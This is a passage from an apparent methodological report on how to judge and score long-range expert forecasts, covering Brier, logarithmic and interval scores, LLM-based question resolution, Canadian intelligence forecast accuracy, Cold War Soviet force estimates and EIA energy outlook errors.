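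Similar topics could also get different ratings. In 1971 the experts were asked about a traffic control system for metropolitan areas of more than about a million people. In 1982 they were asked about a very similar system in wide use in cities of more than half a million. The second sounds harder to achieve, yet Yokoo lists it as partially realised and the first as unrealised. The panels may have had a good reason, but it is impossible to tell without written criteria.

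The middle category matters most for topics that seem to have arrived early. In the 1992 survey, the experts expected 46 life-science topics to take until 2010 or later, and the panels judged 29 of them at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics came early. Yokoo concludes that it is risky to assume that advances in the life sciences must take a long time. That may well be right, but the evidence is weaker than the numbers suggest. A topic due in 2010 that was partly realised in 2009 was hardly early at all. Yokoo also lists thirteen topics, from several fields, that arrived more than five years ahead of schedule, and the panels had rated every one of them as only "partially realized". Here are five of them:

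| Topic in the 1992 survey | Expected year | What a judge would need to know |
|---|---|---|
| AI that mimics the thought process in the brain | 2017 | How close does the imitation have to be? |
| Gene therapy for many genetic diseases | 2016 | How many is "many"? |
| Space tourism around the earth | 2016 | Are a few very rich passengers enough? |
| The mechanism of ageing explained, and used in anti-ageing therapy | 2018 | Does an explanation count without a therapy? |
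| Human efforts help to balance the earth's heat budget | 2016 | What measurement would show a balance? |

A strict judge could have marked all five as unrealised in 2009, in which case the experts would not have been too pessimistic about any of them.

### What went wrong in other gradings

Luke Muehlhauser looked for studies that had graded forecasts made at least ten years ahead, to find out how much a grantmaking foundation should trust such forecasts. In Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, he concludes that it is difficult to learn much from these studies. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge, and others were precise but hard to check. They rarely came with probabilities, or with a simpler forecast to compare them with. The forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, since nobody seemed to have planned to check their forecasts. The studies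 could seldom show why some forecasts were better than others. It was also unclear how much the findings applied to the foundation's own forecasts.

Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. In 1967 someone predicted that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and over by 2000. A later grader found two sources for the actual number, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and over.

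Muehlhauser also commissioned a new grading, Mullins (2018), and then found further problems with it. Mullins treated every forecast as a claim about when something would first happen. A 1975 forecast correctly described the antennas that three deep-space stations would have in 1985, but the study marked it as wrong by 13 years because the antennas had already been there in 1972. A 1978 forecast said that 55.2% of Canadian women aged 15 to 64 would have jobs in 1990. The true figure was 58.5%, which is fairly close, but the study marked the forecast as wrong because the share had reached 55% in 1985. Other forecasts have no first date, such as one that fusion power would not be a significant source of energy in 2000, and the study gave many of these a timing error of zero. A judge has to grade each forecast on what it predicts, which may be what will be true in a certain year, how large a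 quantity will be or when something will first happen.

### Rules for judges

Judges should write down what would count as success before they look for evidence. The Japanese surveys of 1997, 2001 and 2005 all asked about an "artificial intelligence chip" that can understand emotions. A judge today could say that chatbots already recognise emotions in what people write, that recognising an emotion is different from understanding it, or that the topic requires a special chip. Each answer is reasonable, so a judge who chooses among them after looking at the evidence could grade the prediction as either fulfilled or unfulfilled.

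When precise criteria are hard to write for a forecast, the forecasters can name the judges in advance. Muehlhauser describes a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether either of two groups would produce "fairly convincing evidence" of a new kind of nuclear reaction by the end of 2018. Two named people were to decide, and three named physicists would vote if those two disagreed. Muehlhauser warns that using judges is often too expensive. It also makes the forecast partly a guess about how the judges will read the evidence.

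Judges should not see the probability the panel gave. A judge who knows that the panel said 95% may be tempted to count a doubtful case as a success, or as a failure if they dislike the panel. Hiding the number is easy if the coder has put it in its own column. At least two judges should work separately before comparing answers, as the coders do.

Graders need a category for forecasts that nobody can decide. It should record whether the wording is unclear, the evidence is missing or the deadline has not passed. Forecasts in the last group can go back on the list for the next assessment.

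When it is arguable whether some events happened, the grader should report two results, a strict one that counts none of those events as having happened and a lenient one that counts them all. Suppose a panel gives a 90% chance to each of ten events. Seven clearly happen, one clearly does not, and two are arguable. Under the strict reading, seven of the ten happened and the panel looks overconfident. Under the lenient reading, nine happened and the panel looks perfectly calibrated. The lenient reading must count every arguable event as having happened, even when the panel had called it unlikely and counting it makes the panel look worse.

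### Warnings that may have prevented the event

Suppose a panel warns in 2027 that there is a 60% chance that hackers will use a flaw in certain control software to black out a large city by 2030. Electricity companies replace the software, and there is no blackout. The warning may have prevented the blackout, or the panel may have been wrong from the start. The judge should still record that the event did not happen. Somebody nearly always takes some precaution after a serious warning, so if judges counted a miss as a success whenever precautions were taken, almost no warning could be graded as wrong.

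The judge can then note separately whether anyone acted, whether they did so because of the warning, and whether the action was early and large enough to make a difference. It helps to compare places that did nothing. If cities that kept the old software had no blackouts either, the precautions probably explain little, although the cities most at risk may also have been the quickest to act. The judge can also check whether earlier steps in the predicted events happened, such as hackers trying to use the flaw.

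Panels can make this much easier by giving separate probabilities. The panel might have given a 60% chance of a blackout if the companies keep the software, a 10% chance if they replace it, and a 70% chance that they will replace it. Together these imply a 25% chance of a blackout. When the companies do replace the software, the judge can grade the 10% and the 70% and mark the 60% as undecidable. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, suggest writing more questions of this "if X, will Y?" kind because they would be especially valuable to decision-makers. But after a successful precaution, people most want to know whether the 60% was right, and a single case can't settle that.

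A forecast can also help bring about what it predicts. Yokoo found that less important topics came true less often. The experts may have recognised which technologies had a future, or the important topics may have attracted more research money, perhaps partly because of the survey.

### Language models as coders and judges

Bosse and colleagues at the forecasting company FutureSearch have tested language models as judges more directly than most. Their system wrote 1,499 questions about events in late 2025 and decided the answers in January 2026. Three copies of an agent built on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer. The copies disagreed on 131 questions, and an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave another opinion on those. A human expert checked a random 100 of the answers and found four errors. From this the researchers estimate an error rate of 4.9%, with a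 plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%. Newer models have since replaced both, so the rate may now be lower.

In two of the four errors, the system answered yes when the correct answer was no, or the reverse. In the other two, it answered a question it should have called undecidable. The expert found three undecidable questions in the sample, and the system had identified only one of them. On their own, the Gemini agents would not have declared any of the 1,499 questions undecidable.

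Old panel reports are likely to be harder to grade than the system's questions. The system kept only questions that a model had rated "very certainly" answerable by machine, and few sentences in a panel report would pass that test. The agents were also weak at searching databases and at confirming that something had not happened. A lack of news coverage is good evidence that the US has not attacked Greenland, but it is not good evidence that a government has added nothing to a sanctions list, and the Gemini agents got a question of that second kind wrong.

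Even a small error rate can distort the record on rare events. Suppose a panel gives a 2% chance to each of 1,000 disasters and 20 happen, so it is perfectly calibrated. A judge who misgrades 2% of the disasters that happened and 2% of those that didn't will record about 20 false disasters and miss almost none of the real ones. The recorded total will be about 39, so the panel will seem to have underestimated the danger by half. A person should therefore check every rare event that a model marks as having happened.

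Accuracy also depends on the subject. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) cites a single-model system that settled 99.7% of sports questions correctly, but only 84–85% of questions about politics and cryptocurrency. The lower range is probably more relevant to technology panels, which write more about policy than about sports. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026), which examines disputed questions on the betting site Polymarket, reports that models settled existing disputes consistently and reliably but were poor at predicting which questions people would dispute. A grader therefore can't count on a model to identify ambiguous forecasts in advance.

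Models can also do the earlier job of extracting statements, but tests of this often don't measure how many statements they miss. *Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to find news sentences that cite betting odds. A human coder who had not seen the model's answers agreed with 98.7% of the sentences it picked, but the coder checked only those sentences, so the result doesn't show how many it missed. In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), researchers checked by hand what models had extracted from 110 scientific papers, and nearly all the errors were things the models had wrongly included. The researchers had designed the process to miss as little as possible. That is sensible for grading forecasts too, because a person reviewing the extracted statements can delete any that don't belong but can't see which ones are missing.

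Requiring several models to agree doesn't solve the problem. *From Repetition to Recognition* (2026) compares how people and models recognise disinformation narratives. Overall, the models agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but they usually gave yes answers more often. In one test, people flagged 76 possible narratives that did not fit any known type, and all eight model votes agreed on only 12 of them.

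Fine distinctions are also hard for both models and people. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a model classified what chatbots did with a claim after a user had challenged it. With four categories, the model matched two human coders' shared answer only 44.9% of the time. With two categories, whether the chatbot kept the claim or dropped it, the match rose to 85.2%. The human coders agreed with each other on the four categories barely more than the model agreed with one of them. So it is probably better to ask a model two yes-or-no questions, whether a prediction came true under the strict reading and whether it did under the lenient one, than to ask how fully it came true.

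People may be able to do most of the judging themselves. The expert who checked the FutureSearch answers took an average of 13 minutes per question, with some help from AI. At that speed, one person could judge 200 forecasts from a panel report in about 43 hours, and all 1,596 Japanese topics in about nine working weeks. Forecasts from decades ago would probably take longer, because the evidence is harder to find.

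## Scoring forecasts stated as probabilities

The most common score for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between each forecast's probability and its outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster gets 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong gets 1, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25.

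### A worked example

Suppose a panel gives ten events an 80% chance, and nine of them happen. It gives ten others a 30% chance, and two happen.

| Forecasts | Penalty for each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Nine at 80% that happened | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.36 |
| One at 80% that did not | 0.8² = 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Two at 30% that happened | 0.7² = 0.49 | 0.98 |
| Eight at 30% that did not | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.72 |

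The penalties add up to 2.70, and dividing by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.135. Graders usually split this score into three parts to see what kind of mistakes the panel made.

- **Calibration error** compares each stated probability with the share of events that happened. The panel said 80% when 90% happened, and 30% when 20% happened. Both gaps are 0.1, so the average squared gap is 0.01.
- **Discrimination** compares the share that happened in each group with the share that happened overall, known as the base rate. Eleven of the 20 events happened, so the base rate is 55%. Both groups are 0.35 away from it, and 0.35² is 0.1225.
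- **Uncertainty** is the base rate multiplied by one minus the base rate, or 0.55 × 0.45 = 0.2475. Someone who knew only the base rate, and gave every event a 55% chance, would get this score.

The Brier score is the calibration error minus the discrimination plus the uncertainty: 0.01 − 0.1225 + 0.2475 = 0.135. If the panel had said 90% and 20%, its calibration error would have been zero, but its score would have improved only to 0.125. Most of its error comes from not knowing which events in each group would happen.

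The three parts add up exactly only if every forecast in a group has the same probability. The groups also need to be large. If each of the 20 forecasts had a slightly different probability and formed its own group, the share that happened in each group would be 0% or 100%, and discrimination would look perfect.

Uncertainty depends on the events, so comparing the Brier scores of panels that answered different questions is misleading. If 2% of the events on a long list happen, a panel that gives each one a 2% chance scores about 0.02 without knowing anything about which ones will happen. Skill scores, which measure a panel against a simpler forecaster on the same questions, are better for comparing panels.

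### Calibration curves

To draw a calibration curve, a grader groups the forecasts by probability and plots one point for each group, with the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the share of events that happened on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated panel has every point on the diagonal. In the example, 90% of the events the panel forecast at 80% happened, which puts that point above the diagonal, and 20% of the events it forecast at 30% happened, which puts that point below. This pattern indicates underconfidence. An overconfident panel has the reverse pattern, and a panel that exaggerates the chance of everything has all its points below the diagonal.

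The chart should show the number of forecasts behind each point. In an early test of their method on ten documents, Lehner and colleagues had 15 events with an implied probability of about 60%, of which seven happened, and 34 at about 80%, of which 28 happened. The seven events at the 60% point are 47% of the total there, but perfect calibration would have meant nine, and a difference of two could easily be luck. The same caution applies to the invented panel, since ten events that each had a true 80% chance would produce nine or more successes over a third of the time.

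### The logarithmic score

The logarithmic score uses only the probability that the panel gave to what actually happened. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, and the score is the average penalty. The panel in the example gets 0.444, compared with 0.693 for someone who always says 50%. Lower is better, as with the Brier score, but the penalties for confident mistakes are much larger:

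| Probability given to an event that did not happen | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 100% | 1 | Infinite |

The choice between the Brier score and the logarithmic score matters most for rare disasters. Suppose ten out of 1,000 possible disasters happen. One panel gave each a 1% chance and another gave each a 0.01% chance. The second panel understated the danger a hundredfold, which could have led a government to spend far too little on precautions. Yet its Brier score is only about 1% worse, at 0.0100 against 0.0099. Its logarithmic score is about 65% worse, at 0.092 against 0.056.

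A single forecast can decide a panel's logarithmic score. If a panel says 100% once and is wrong, its score is infinite, however good its other forecasts were. The same happens if the panel was right but a judge recorded the wrong outcome. A grader can treat all probabilities above 99% as 99%, and those below 1% as 1%, but should choose these limits before seeing the outcomes because the limits set the penalty for a confident miss. The Brier score is the safer main measure for ordinary forecasts, with the logarithmic score added for rare and serious events.

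### Why honesty gives the best expected score

Suppose an expert believes an event has a 70% chance of happening and is deciding what probability, *q*, to report. The expected Brier penalty is 0.7 × (1 − *q*)² + 0.3 × *q*², which simplifies to 0.21 + (*q* − 0.7)². The 0.21 is fixed, but reporting 70% reduces the other term to zero. For any probability *p* the expert believes, the expected penalty is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)², which is lowest when *q* equals *p*.

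The expected logarithmic penalty is −*p* ln *q* − (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *q*). It falls as *q* rises towards *p* and increases once *q* passes *p*, so it is again lowest when forecasters state the probability they believe.

The average absolute gap between probability and outcome is easier to explain than the average squared gap, but it lacks this property. The expert who believes an event is 70% likely expects a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% and only 0.30 for saying 100%, so a panel that knew graders would use only absolute errors would have a reason to exaggerate. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports and a prediction market*, published absolute errors because they are easy to understand, but also calculated Brier scores to check that the results were substantively the same.

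Even the Brier and logarithmic scores encourage honest forecasts only if the questions are fixed and the forecaster wants the best expected score. An expert who can choose the questions can improve either score by picking easy ones. An expert who cares only about finishing first out of fifty may do better by gambling on probabilities they don't believe.

### How accurate were the Canadian analysts?

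Mandel and Barnes's 2014 study of the Canadian unit is the fullest public test of these measures on intelligence work. Fifteen analysts wrote the reports between March 2005 and December 2011. The reports contained 3,881 judgements, of which 2,315 were unconditional forecasts. The rest were conditional forecasts or explanations of past and current events. Analysts gave numerical probabilities for 1,943 of the unconditional forecasts, using nine permitted values from 0 to 10 out of 10. Two experts from outside the division judged the outcomes and found 1,562 clear enough to score. Removing forecasts by teams and those with missing details left 1,514. Both experts judged a sample of 50 forecasts and agreed on 90% of them.

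The Brier score was 0.074, which is the calibration error (0.016) minus discrimination (0.182) plus uncertainty (0.240). Dividing discrimination by uncertainty gives the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts explained, which was 76%. By another measure of discrimination, the event that happened had the higher probability in 94% of randomly chosen pairs of one event that happened and one that did not, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 50%.

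The analysts' probabilities typically differed from how often the events happened by about 13 percentage points, the square root of the calibration error. Nearly all of this gap came from underconfidence. On average, the probabilities were 7.6 points too close to 50%. The analysts gave very few probabilities between 40% and 60%, so overuse of "fifty-fifty" doesn't explain the underconfidence. They usually chose the correct side of 50% but gave less extreme probabilities than their record justified.

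Mandel, Barnes and Richards (2014), in *A quantitative assessment of the quality of strategic intelligence forecasts*, also found good accuracy and underconfidence in 1,422 Canadian forecasts. Their sample included reports by committees drawn from several departments, whose work is closer to that of a consensus panel. This sample probably overlaps with the other one, so it does not independently confirm the result.

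### Seniority, difficulty and importance

Senior analysts, generally those with at least four years in the unit, were better than junior ones at distinguishing events that happened from events that didn't. They scored 95% against 91% on the measure that compares pairs of events. Experience may have helped, but managers didn't assign topics at random, and better forecasters may have stayed longer. Senior and junior analysts showed no clear difference in underconfidence.

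The analysts discriminated better on easier forecasts (97%) than on harder ones (91%). They were also more underconfident on the harder ones, by a median of about 11 points compared with four on the easier ones. This is surprising because people in most studies are overconfident about hard questions. The analysts were more underconfident on forecasts that mattered more to policymakers (by seven points) than on those that mattered less (four points), but they discriminated about equally well on both.

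Mandel and Barnes think that analysts become cautious when they will have to defend a forecast to managers and officials, especially on an important subject. The pattern fits that explanation, but difficulty and importance together accounted for only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence. Training may also contribute. It warns intelligence analysts about overconfidence and virtually ignores underconfidence, as Mandel and Tetlock point out in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* (2018). Those warnings could make an analyst who is already too cautious even more so.

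### Correcting underconfidence afterwards

To correct the analysts' underconfidence, Mandel and Barnes used this formula, where *f* is the original probability and *t* the corrected one:

*t* = *f*ᵃ / (*f*ᵃ + (1 − *f*)ᵃ)

When *a* is 1, the probabilities stay the same. Larger values move every probability except 50% towards 0% or 100%. The researchers tried values from 1 to 3 and got the best calibration at 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92%. The calibration error fell from 0.016 to 0.0018, and the typical gap fell from about 13 percentage points to four. Because the formula keeps different probabilities distinct, it leaves discrimination unchanged, so the Brier score falls only from 0.074 to about 0.060.

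They also made a simpler version that uses the unit's own scale. It changes 60% to 75%, 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%, with matching changes below 50%. The typical gap was still less than five points. But a policymaker may take 100% as a promise, and one failure at 100% would make the logarithmic score infinite, so a unit that adopted this version would do better to stop at 98% or 99%.

The researchers chose and tested the correction on the same forecasts, so it probably looks somewhat better than it would on new ones. It would be fairer to choose *a* using the forecasts from 2005 to 2008 and test it on those from 2009 to 2011. Mandel and Barnes warn other organisations not to copy the correction without studying their own forecasts. Readers who have learned that a unit is timid may already be adjusting its forecasts, so a unit that adopts the correction would also have to tell them.

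### Were the questions easy?

Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, addressed this objection with a larger set of 3,622 forecasts. They could score 2,013 of these after translating the probability words into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the forecasts were again underconfident.

Easy questions probably don't explain most of the result. If they did, the reports' key judgements, which are the main conclusions for policymakers, should have done worse than the rest, but they did just as well. Forecasts at 5% or below, or 95% or above, should have discriminated best, since analysts are most certain about easy questions, but they discriminated less well than the others. In the 2014 study, discrimination was high even among the forecasts that experts had rated as harder.

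Even with these checks, rewording forecasts can make them seem more informative than they are. Suppose an analyst gives each of 200 countries a 5% chance of a coup, and ten have one. The analyst has no idea which countries are at risk, so discrimination is zero. Now reword half the forecasts as a 95% chance of *no* coup, and suppose five of the ten coups are in that half. The Brier score stays at 0.0475, but the base rate rises from 5% to 50%. The forecasts now appear to explain 81% of the variation in outcomes, although the analyst knows no more than before.

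The Canadian forecasts included both positive and negative statements, such as that a president would or would not be elected. Some of the 76% could therefore reflect knowledge that dramatic changes are rare, rather than knowledge of where they would happen. A grader could test this by rewording each forecast as a change from the existing situation and recalculating discrimination. Rewording would not change the Brier score, so another good test would be to compare that score with the score for always predicting "no change". The fields listed for Mandel and Barnes's public dataset include the probability, outcome and difficulty, but not the wording, so rewording the forecasts would require the original text.

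### What the missing forecasts could hide

In the 2014 study, about a fifth of the forecasts with numerical probabilities had unclear outcomes. When the researchers coded these outcomes as partial, such as 0.75 for an event that had mostly happened, the Brier score rose from 0.074 to 0.090. In another check, they added the forecasts worded too vaguely for a number, such as those using "could" or "might", and counted each as 50%, which gave a score of 0.097.

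Using partial outcomes is lenient because it limits how far any forecast can miss. A much harsher test assumes that all 381 unclear forecasts were wrong and that analysts had been 80% sure of each. The score would then be about 0.19, which is still better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The forecasts with missing outcomes could therefore contain a good deal of error, but the record as a whole is unlikely to be worthless.

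The gap is larger in the 2017 study, where the researchers could not score 1,609 forecasts, or 44%. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* reports that the analysts still did far better than several kinds of guessing when all of these forecasts were counted as 50%. But that calculation also suggests that the unscored forecasts gave readers little information. If the other 2,013 had scored 0.074, as in the 2014 study, the average for the whole set would have been about 0.15, or twice as high.

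Policymakers also saw the forecasts in words instead of numbers. Mandel (2015), in *Accuracy of Intelligence Forecasts From the Intelligence Consumer's Perspective*, rescored the forecasts using the median meaning that people in an experiment gave each word, and accuracy was no worse. Mandel and Irwin later found that forecasts lose substantial accuracy if readers rely on their own interpretations. The two results probably differ because a median hides disagreement. If half of readers take a word to mean 60% and half take it to mean 90%, the median may be about right even though most readers have misunderstood the forecast.

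### Error bars when forecasts share a cause

Error bars show how much a score might have differed by luck. For independent forecasts, a grader divides the standard deviation of the penalties by the square root of the number of forecasts to get the standard error. The error bars extend about two standard errors either side of the average penalty. For the 20 forecasts in the worked example, they would run from roughly 0.06 to 0.21.

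Forecasts in the same report are seldom independent. If a report makes ten forecasts that all depend on whether a president stays in power, an unexpected coup could make all ten wrong. Suppose ten reports contain ten forecasts each, and errors within a report have a correlation of 0.5. The usual correction divides the number of forecasts by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5, which is 5.5. The 100 forecasts then provide about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the error bars should be 2.3 times as wide as they would be if all 100 were independent.

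A grader can avoid estimating the correlation by resampling whole reports. A computer draws ten reports at random from the ten, so some may appear more than once and others not at all, and calculates the score. After several thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the scores gives the range. If one event affected several reports, the grader should resample those reports as a group. The Canadian study covered 2011, when uprisings spread across the Arab world, so the outcomes of many of its forecasts about different countries may have shared a cause. This method works poorly for a panel with only three or four rounds, however many forecasts each round contains, because there are too few groups to resample.

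Mandel and Barnes give a 99% range of 7.0 to 8.2 points for the average underconfidence. They appear to have treated all 1,514 forecasts as independent and left out the role of chance in whether each event happened. A rough recalculation that includes chance gives 6 to 9 points. This wider range would reach zero only if the forecasts contained no more information than about 67 independent ones, or one for every 23 in the study. That would require very heavy overlap among the forecasts, so the underconfidence is probably real, though its size is less certain than the published range suggests.

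### Do the Canadian results apply to US estimates?

The public evidence on American intelligence is much thinner and less encouraging. Lehner and colleagues could judge 26 forecasts from the declassified part of the national estimate on Iraq and 37 from one on terrorism. The average absolute error was 0.486 for Iraq and 0.285 for terrorism, compared with 0.5 for giving every forecast a 50% probability. Two estimates are far too few to judge the whole series, and the errors are larger because the estimates tend to leave out obvious forecasts.

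Stastny and Lehner studied 99 forecasts from 41 classified reports published between October 2012 and May 2014. Analysts from several agencies wrote each report together, which makes the reports similar to national estimates, though Stastny and Lehner don't identify them as such. Readers inferred the forecasts' probabilities, and Mandel calculated the Brier score for those probabilities in a 2019 commentary on the study.

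| | Canadian reports | US multi-agency reports |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts | 1,514 | 99 |
| Who supplied the probabilities | The analysts | Later readers |
| Brier score | 0.074 | 0.252 |
| Calibration error | 0.016 | 0.097 |
| Main fault | Too close to 50% | Events too likely |

A Brier score of 0.252 is slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. The reports seemed to predict far too many events. Of the 24 events with an implied probability between 60% and 80%, only eight happened. The Canadian correction would have raised a 70% forecast to 87%, making this problem worse.

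Mandel argues that the readers contaminated the scores with their own opinions, which they had just written down. Their personal forecasts correlated at 0.52 with the probabilities they inferred from the reports. Lehner and Stastny (2019), in *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, reply that two forecasts of the same events should be correlated anyway. Someone who guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a weather website's forecast will produce two similar lists, because both will be higher in summer. To allow for this, they compared each reader's inferred probabilities with other readers' personal forecasts and found an average correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.43 for the reader's own forecasts. They estimate that personal bias explains about 12% of the variation in the inferred probabilities.

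That seems too little to explain such poor calibration. The questions may have contributed, because the researchers often replaced a vague passage with a precise event. In their invented example, a warning of "widespread fighting" becomes a clash that kills at least 100 people within a week. The precise event is less likely than the vague one, and readers may not have lowered their probabilities enough. But errors were slightly larger on the 28 questions that kept the reports' vague language than on the precise ones, so this can't be the whole explanation either. Stastny and Lehner suspect that the questions were unusually hard.

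The Canadian results are therefore good evidence about one well-run unit but weak evidence about American estimates. Nobody seems to have published a comparable score for a large set of US national estimates, based on probabilities that the authors recorded themselves. The US estimates of Soviet missile forces left a longer record, but much of it is quantities and ranges, which need different scores.

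## Scoring ranges, quantities and dates

A range can be graded only if the panel states how likely the true value is to fall inside it. A panel that gives a 90% range of 20 to 40 missiles thinks there is a 90% chance that the true number is within that range. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside a panel's ranges. If only 60% of outcomes fall inside its 90% ranges, the ranges are too narrow and the panel was overconfident.

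Coverage is easy to calculate and to manipulate. A panel can get perfect coverage by always answering "between zero and a billion". It can also hit a 90% target exactly over 20 forecasts by giving 18 absurdly wide ranges and two absurdly narrow ones. Coverage also depends on luck. Even if a panel's 90% ranges are exactly right, 16 or fewer of 20 independent outcomes will fall inside them about 13% of the time.

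### The interval score

The interval score penalizes both width and misses:

score = width + (2/α) × distance by which the outcome misses the range

Here α is the probability left outside the range. For a 90% range, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the range adds 20 points to the score. Lower scores are better.

| 90% range | Outcome | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
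|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 40 | 46 | 20 | 20 × 6 = 120 | 140 |
| 10 to 60 | 46 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 20 to 40 | 35 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| 10 to 60 | 35 | 50 | 0 | 50 |

The narrow range scores better than the wide one if the outcome is 35 and much worse if it is 46. The penalty for missing is larger when the panel claimed more confidence. If both had been 50% ranges, the penalty would have been only four points for each unit outside the range, and the narrow range would have scored 44 with an outcome of 46, slightly better than the wide one.

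Like the Brier score, the interval score rewards honesty. If an expert raises the top of a 90% range by one unit, the extra width always adds one penalty point, but it removes about 20 if the outcome lies above the range. Raising the top therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of an outcome above it is more than one in twenty. The same reasoning applies at the bottom, so the best range leaves a 5% chance on each side.

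The score is in the units of the quantity, so a grader can't average a score in degrees with one in dollars. The grader can instead divide each score by a baseline's score on the same question. Another option, for quantities that can grow many times over, is to take logarithms before scoring, so that a forecast of twice the actual value is penalized as much as a forecast of half of it.

### Signed error

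When a panel gives one number instead of a range, the usual measure is the absolute error, the distance between forecast and outcome. This doesn't show whether the forecast was too high or too low. Suppose one panel's forecasts are too high by 10 half the time and too low by 10 the other half, while another's are always too high by 10. Both have an average absolute error of 10, but readers could correct only the second panel's forecasts by subtracting 10.

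Signed error, the forecast minus the outcome, shows this, averaging zero for the first panel and plus 10 for the second. Graders can do the same for ranges by counting misses above and below separately. A panel with good 90% ranges should have about as many misses above as below.

### Dates that have not arrived

A grader can subtract the actual year from the predicted one only for technologies that have arrived, and leaving out the rest distorts the result. Suppose a panel expects ten technologies in 2030, and two have arrived when a grader checks in 2028. Both are early, so a grader who averages the errors for those two alone will conclude that the panel was too pessimistic, even if the other eight never arrive.

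A better method is to ask what probability the panel gave to the event happening by now, and to score that as an ordinary yes-or-no forecast. This table shows the Brier penalties for the median LEAP expert's forecast about governments restricting the first release of an AI system, in two possible futures:

| End of year | Probability given | Penalty if it happens in 2029 | Penalty if it has not happened by 2034 |
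|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25% | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 2030 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2034 | 75% | 0.06 | 0.56 |

A grader who checks between forecast dates has to interpolate, and should choose the rule beforehand. Linear interpolation gives 37.5% for the end of 2029. The grader should average repeated checks on one event into a single score, because they are not separate evidence.

Japan's surveys gave only a median year for each topic, which is too little to score topics individually but enough to test them as a group. If the median years were well calibrated, about half the topics should have been realised by their median year. The test is rough, because the median of many experts' best guesses is not the same as a year by which each expert thought the topic had an even chance of being realised. It would still provide more information about timing than the 70% realisation rate does.

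### US estimates of Soviet forces

The errors in American forecasts of Soviet weapons changed direction from one decade to the next. According to The Strategy Bridge's *National Styles, Strategic Empathy, and Cold War Nuclear Strategy* (2022), US estimators in 1955 expected the Soviet Union to have nearly 800 heavy bombers by 1960. Because the United States had built a large bomber fleet, they assumed the Soviets would too, although the Soviets had little experience of long-range bombing. Americans feared a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", but neither appeared.

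In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared forecasts that US defence secretaries had made in the 1960s with the numbers of missiles and bombers the Soviets later deployed. The actual number was usually above the top of the forecast range. This contradicted the belief, held by many people by the early 1970s, that the United States always exaggerated the Soviet threat. When the two countries agreed to limit their launchers for intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) in 1972, the Soviet ceiling was 1,618 and the American one 1,054.

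That is very poor coverage on almost any reading of the ranges. A 90% range should miss on the low side about one time in twenty, and even a 50% range only about one time in four. But Wohlstetter's comparisons were far from independent. A forecast made in 1964 for 1969 and one made in 1965 for 1970 both depended on whether the Soviets would keep building after they had caught up. One misjudgement about Soviet intentions could explain most of the misses.

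Critics objected to his choice of years and weapons, since his comparisons began after the missile gap. The argument was still going at the end of the decade, when the two governments were concluding the SALT II arms treaty. A writer in The New York Review of Books argued that twenty years of predictions about the Soviet threat were a reason to doubt the latest ones. People then feared a "window of vulnerability", in which Soviet missiles could destroy America's land-based missiles in a first strike.

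Later evidence supports the critics about the 1970s. Pavel Podvig, in *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), concludes that the United States seriously overestimated what Soviet ICBMs could do and that the window never existed. Some intelligence projections put the Soviet ICBM force at as many as 14,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. By Podvig's account, the Soviets matched the American ICBM force of about 2,200 warheads in the mid-1970s and were adding about 500 a year. Ten more years at that pace would have brought them to about 7,200, and reaching 14,000 would have required more than double the pace.

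Wohlstetter and his critics could therefore both be right, because they were grading different decades and partly different quantities. Wohlstetter counted launchers and bombers, while the later overestimates concerned warheads and what the missiles could do. A reader who had learned from the 1960s to adjust every estimate upwards would have made the errors of the 1970s worse. Signed error justifies a correction only if it has kept the same direction over several periods for the same quantity.

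### The US government's energy outlooks

The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, has a much fuller record. It publishes projections of energy production, use and prices in its Annual Energy Outlook, and periodically compares old editions with what happened. The newest comparison, *Annual Energy Outlook Retrospective 2025* (2026), replaces the error tables of earlier reviews with charts and a data file. The figures below come from EIA's *Annual Energy Outlook 2022 Retrospective* (2022), which covers the main projection, or "Reference case", in editions since 1994, but only since 2007 for individual sources of electricity.

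| Quantity | Average absolute error | Share of projections that were too high |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear generation | 3.9% | 63% |
| Total energy consumption | 9.2% | 81% |
| Energy-related CO₂ emissions | 14.6% | 80% |
| Natural gas generation | 19.8% | 8% |
| Wind generation | 29.4% | 16% |
| Imported crude oil price, after inflation | 45.6% | 33% |
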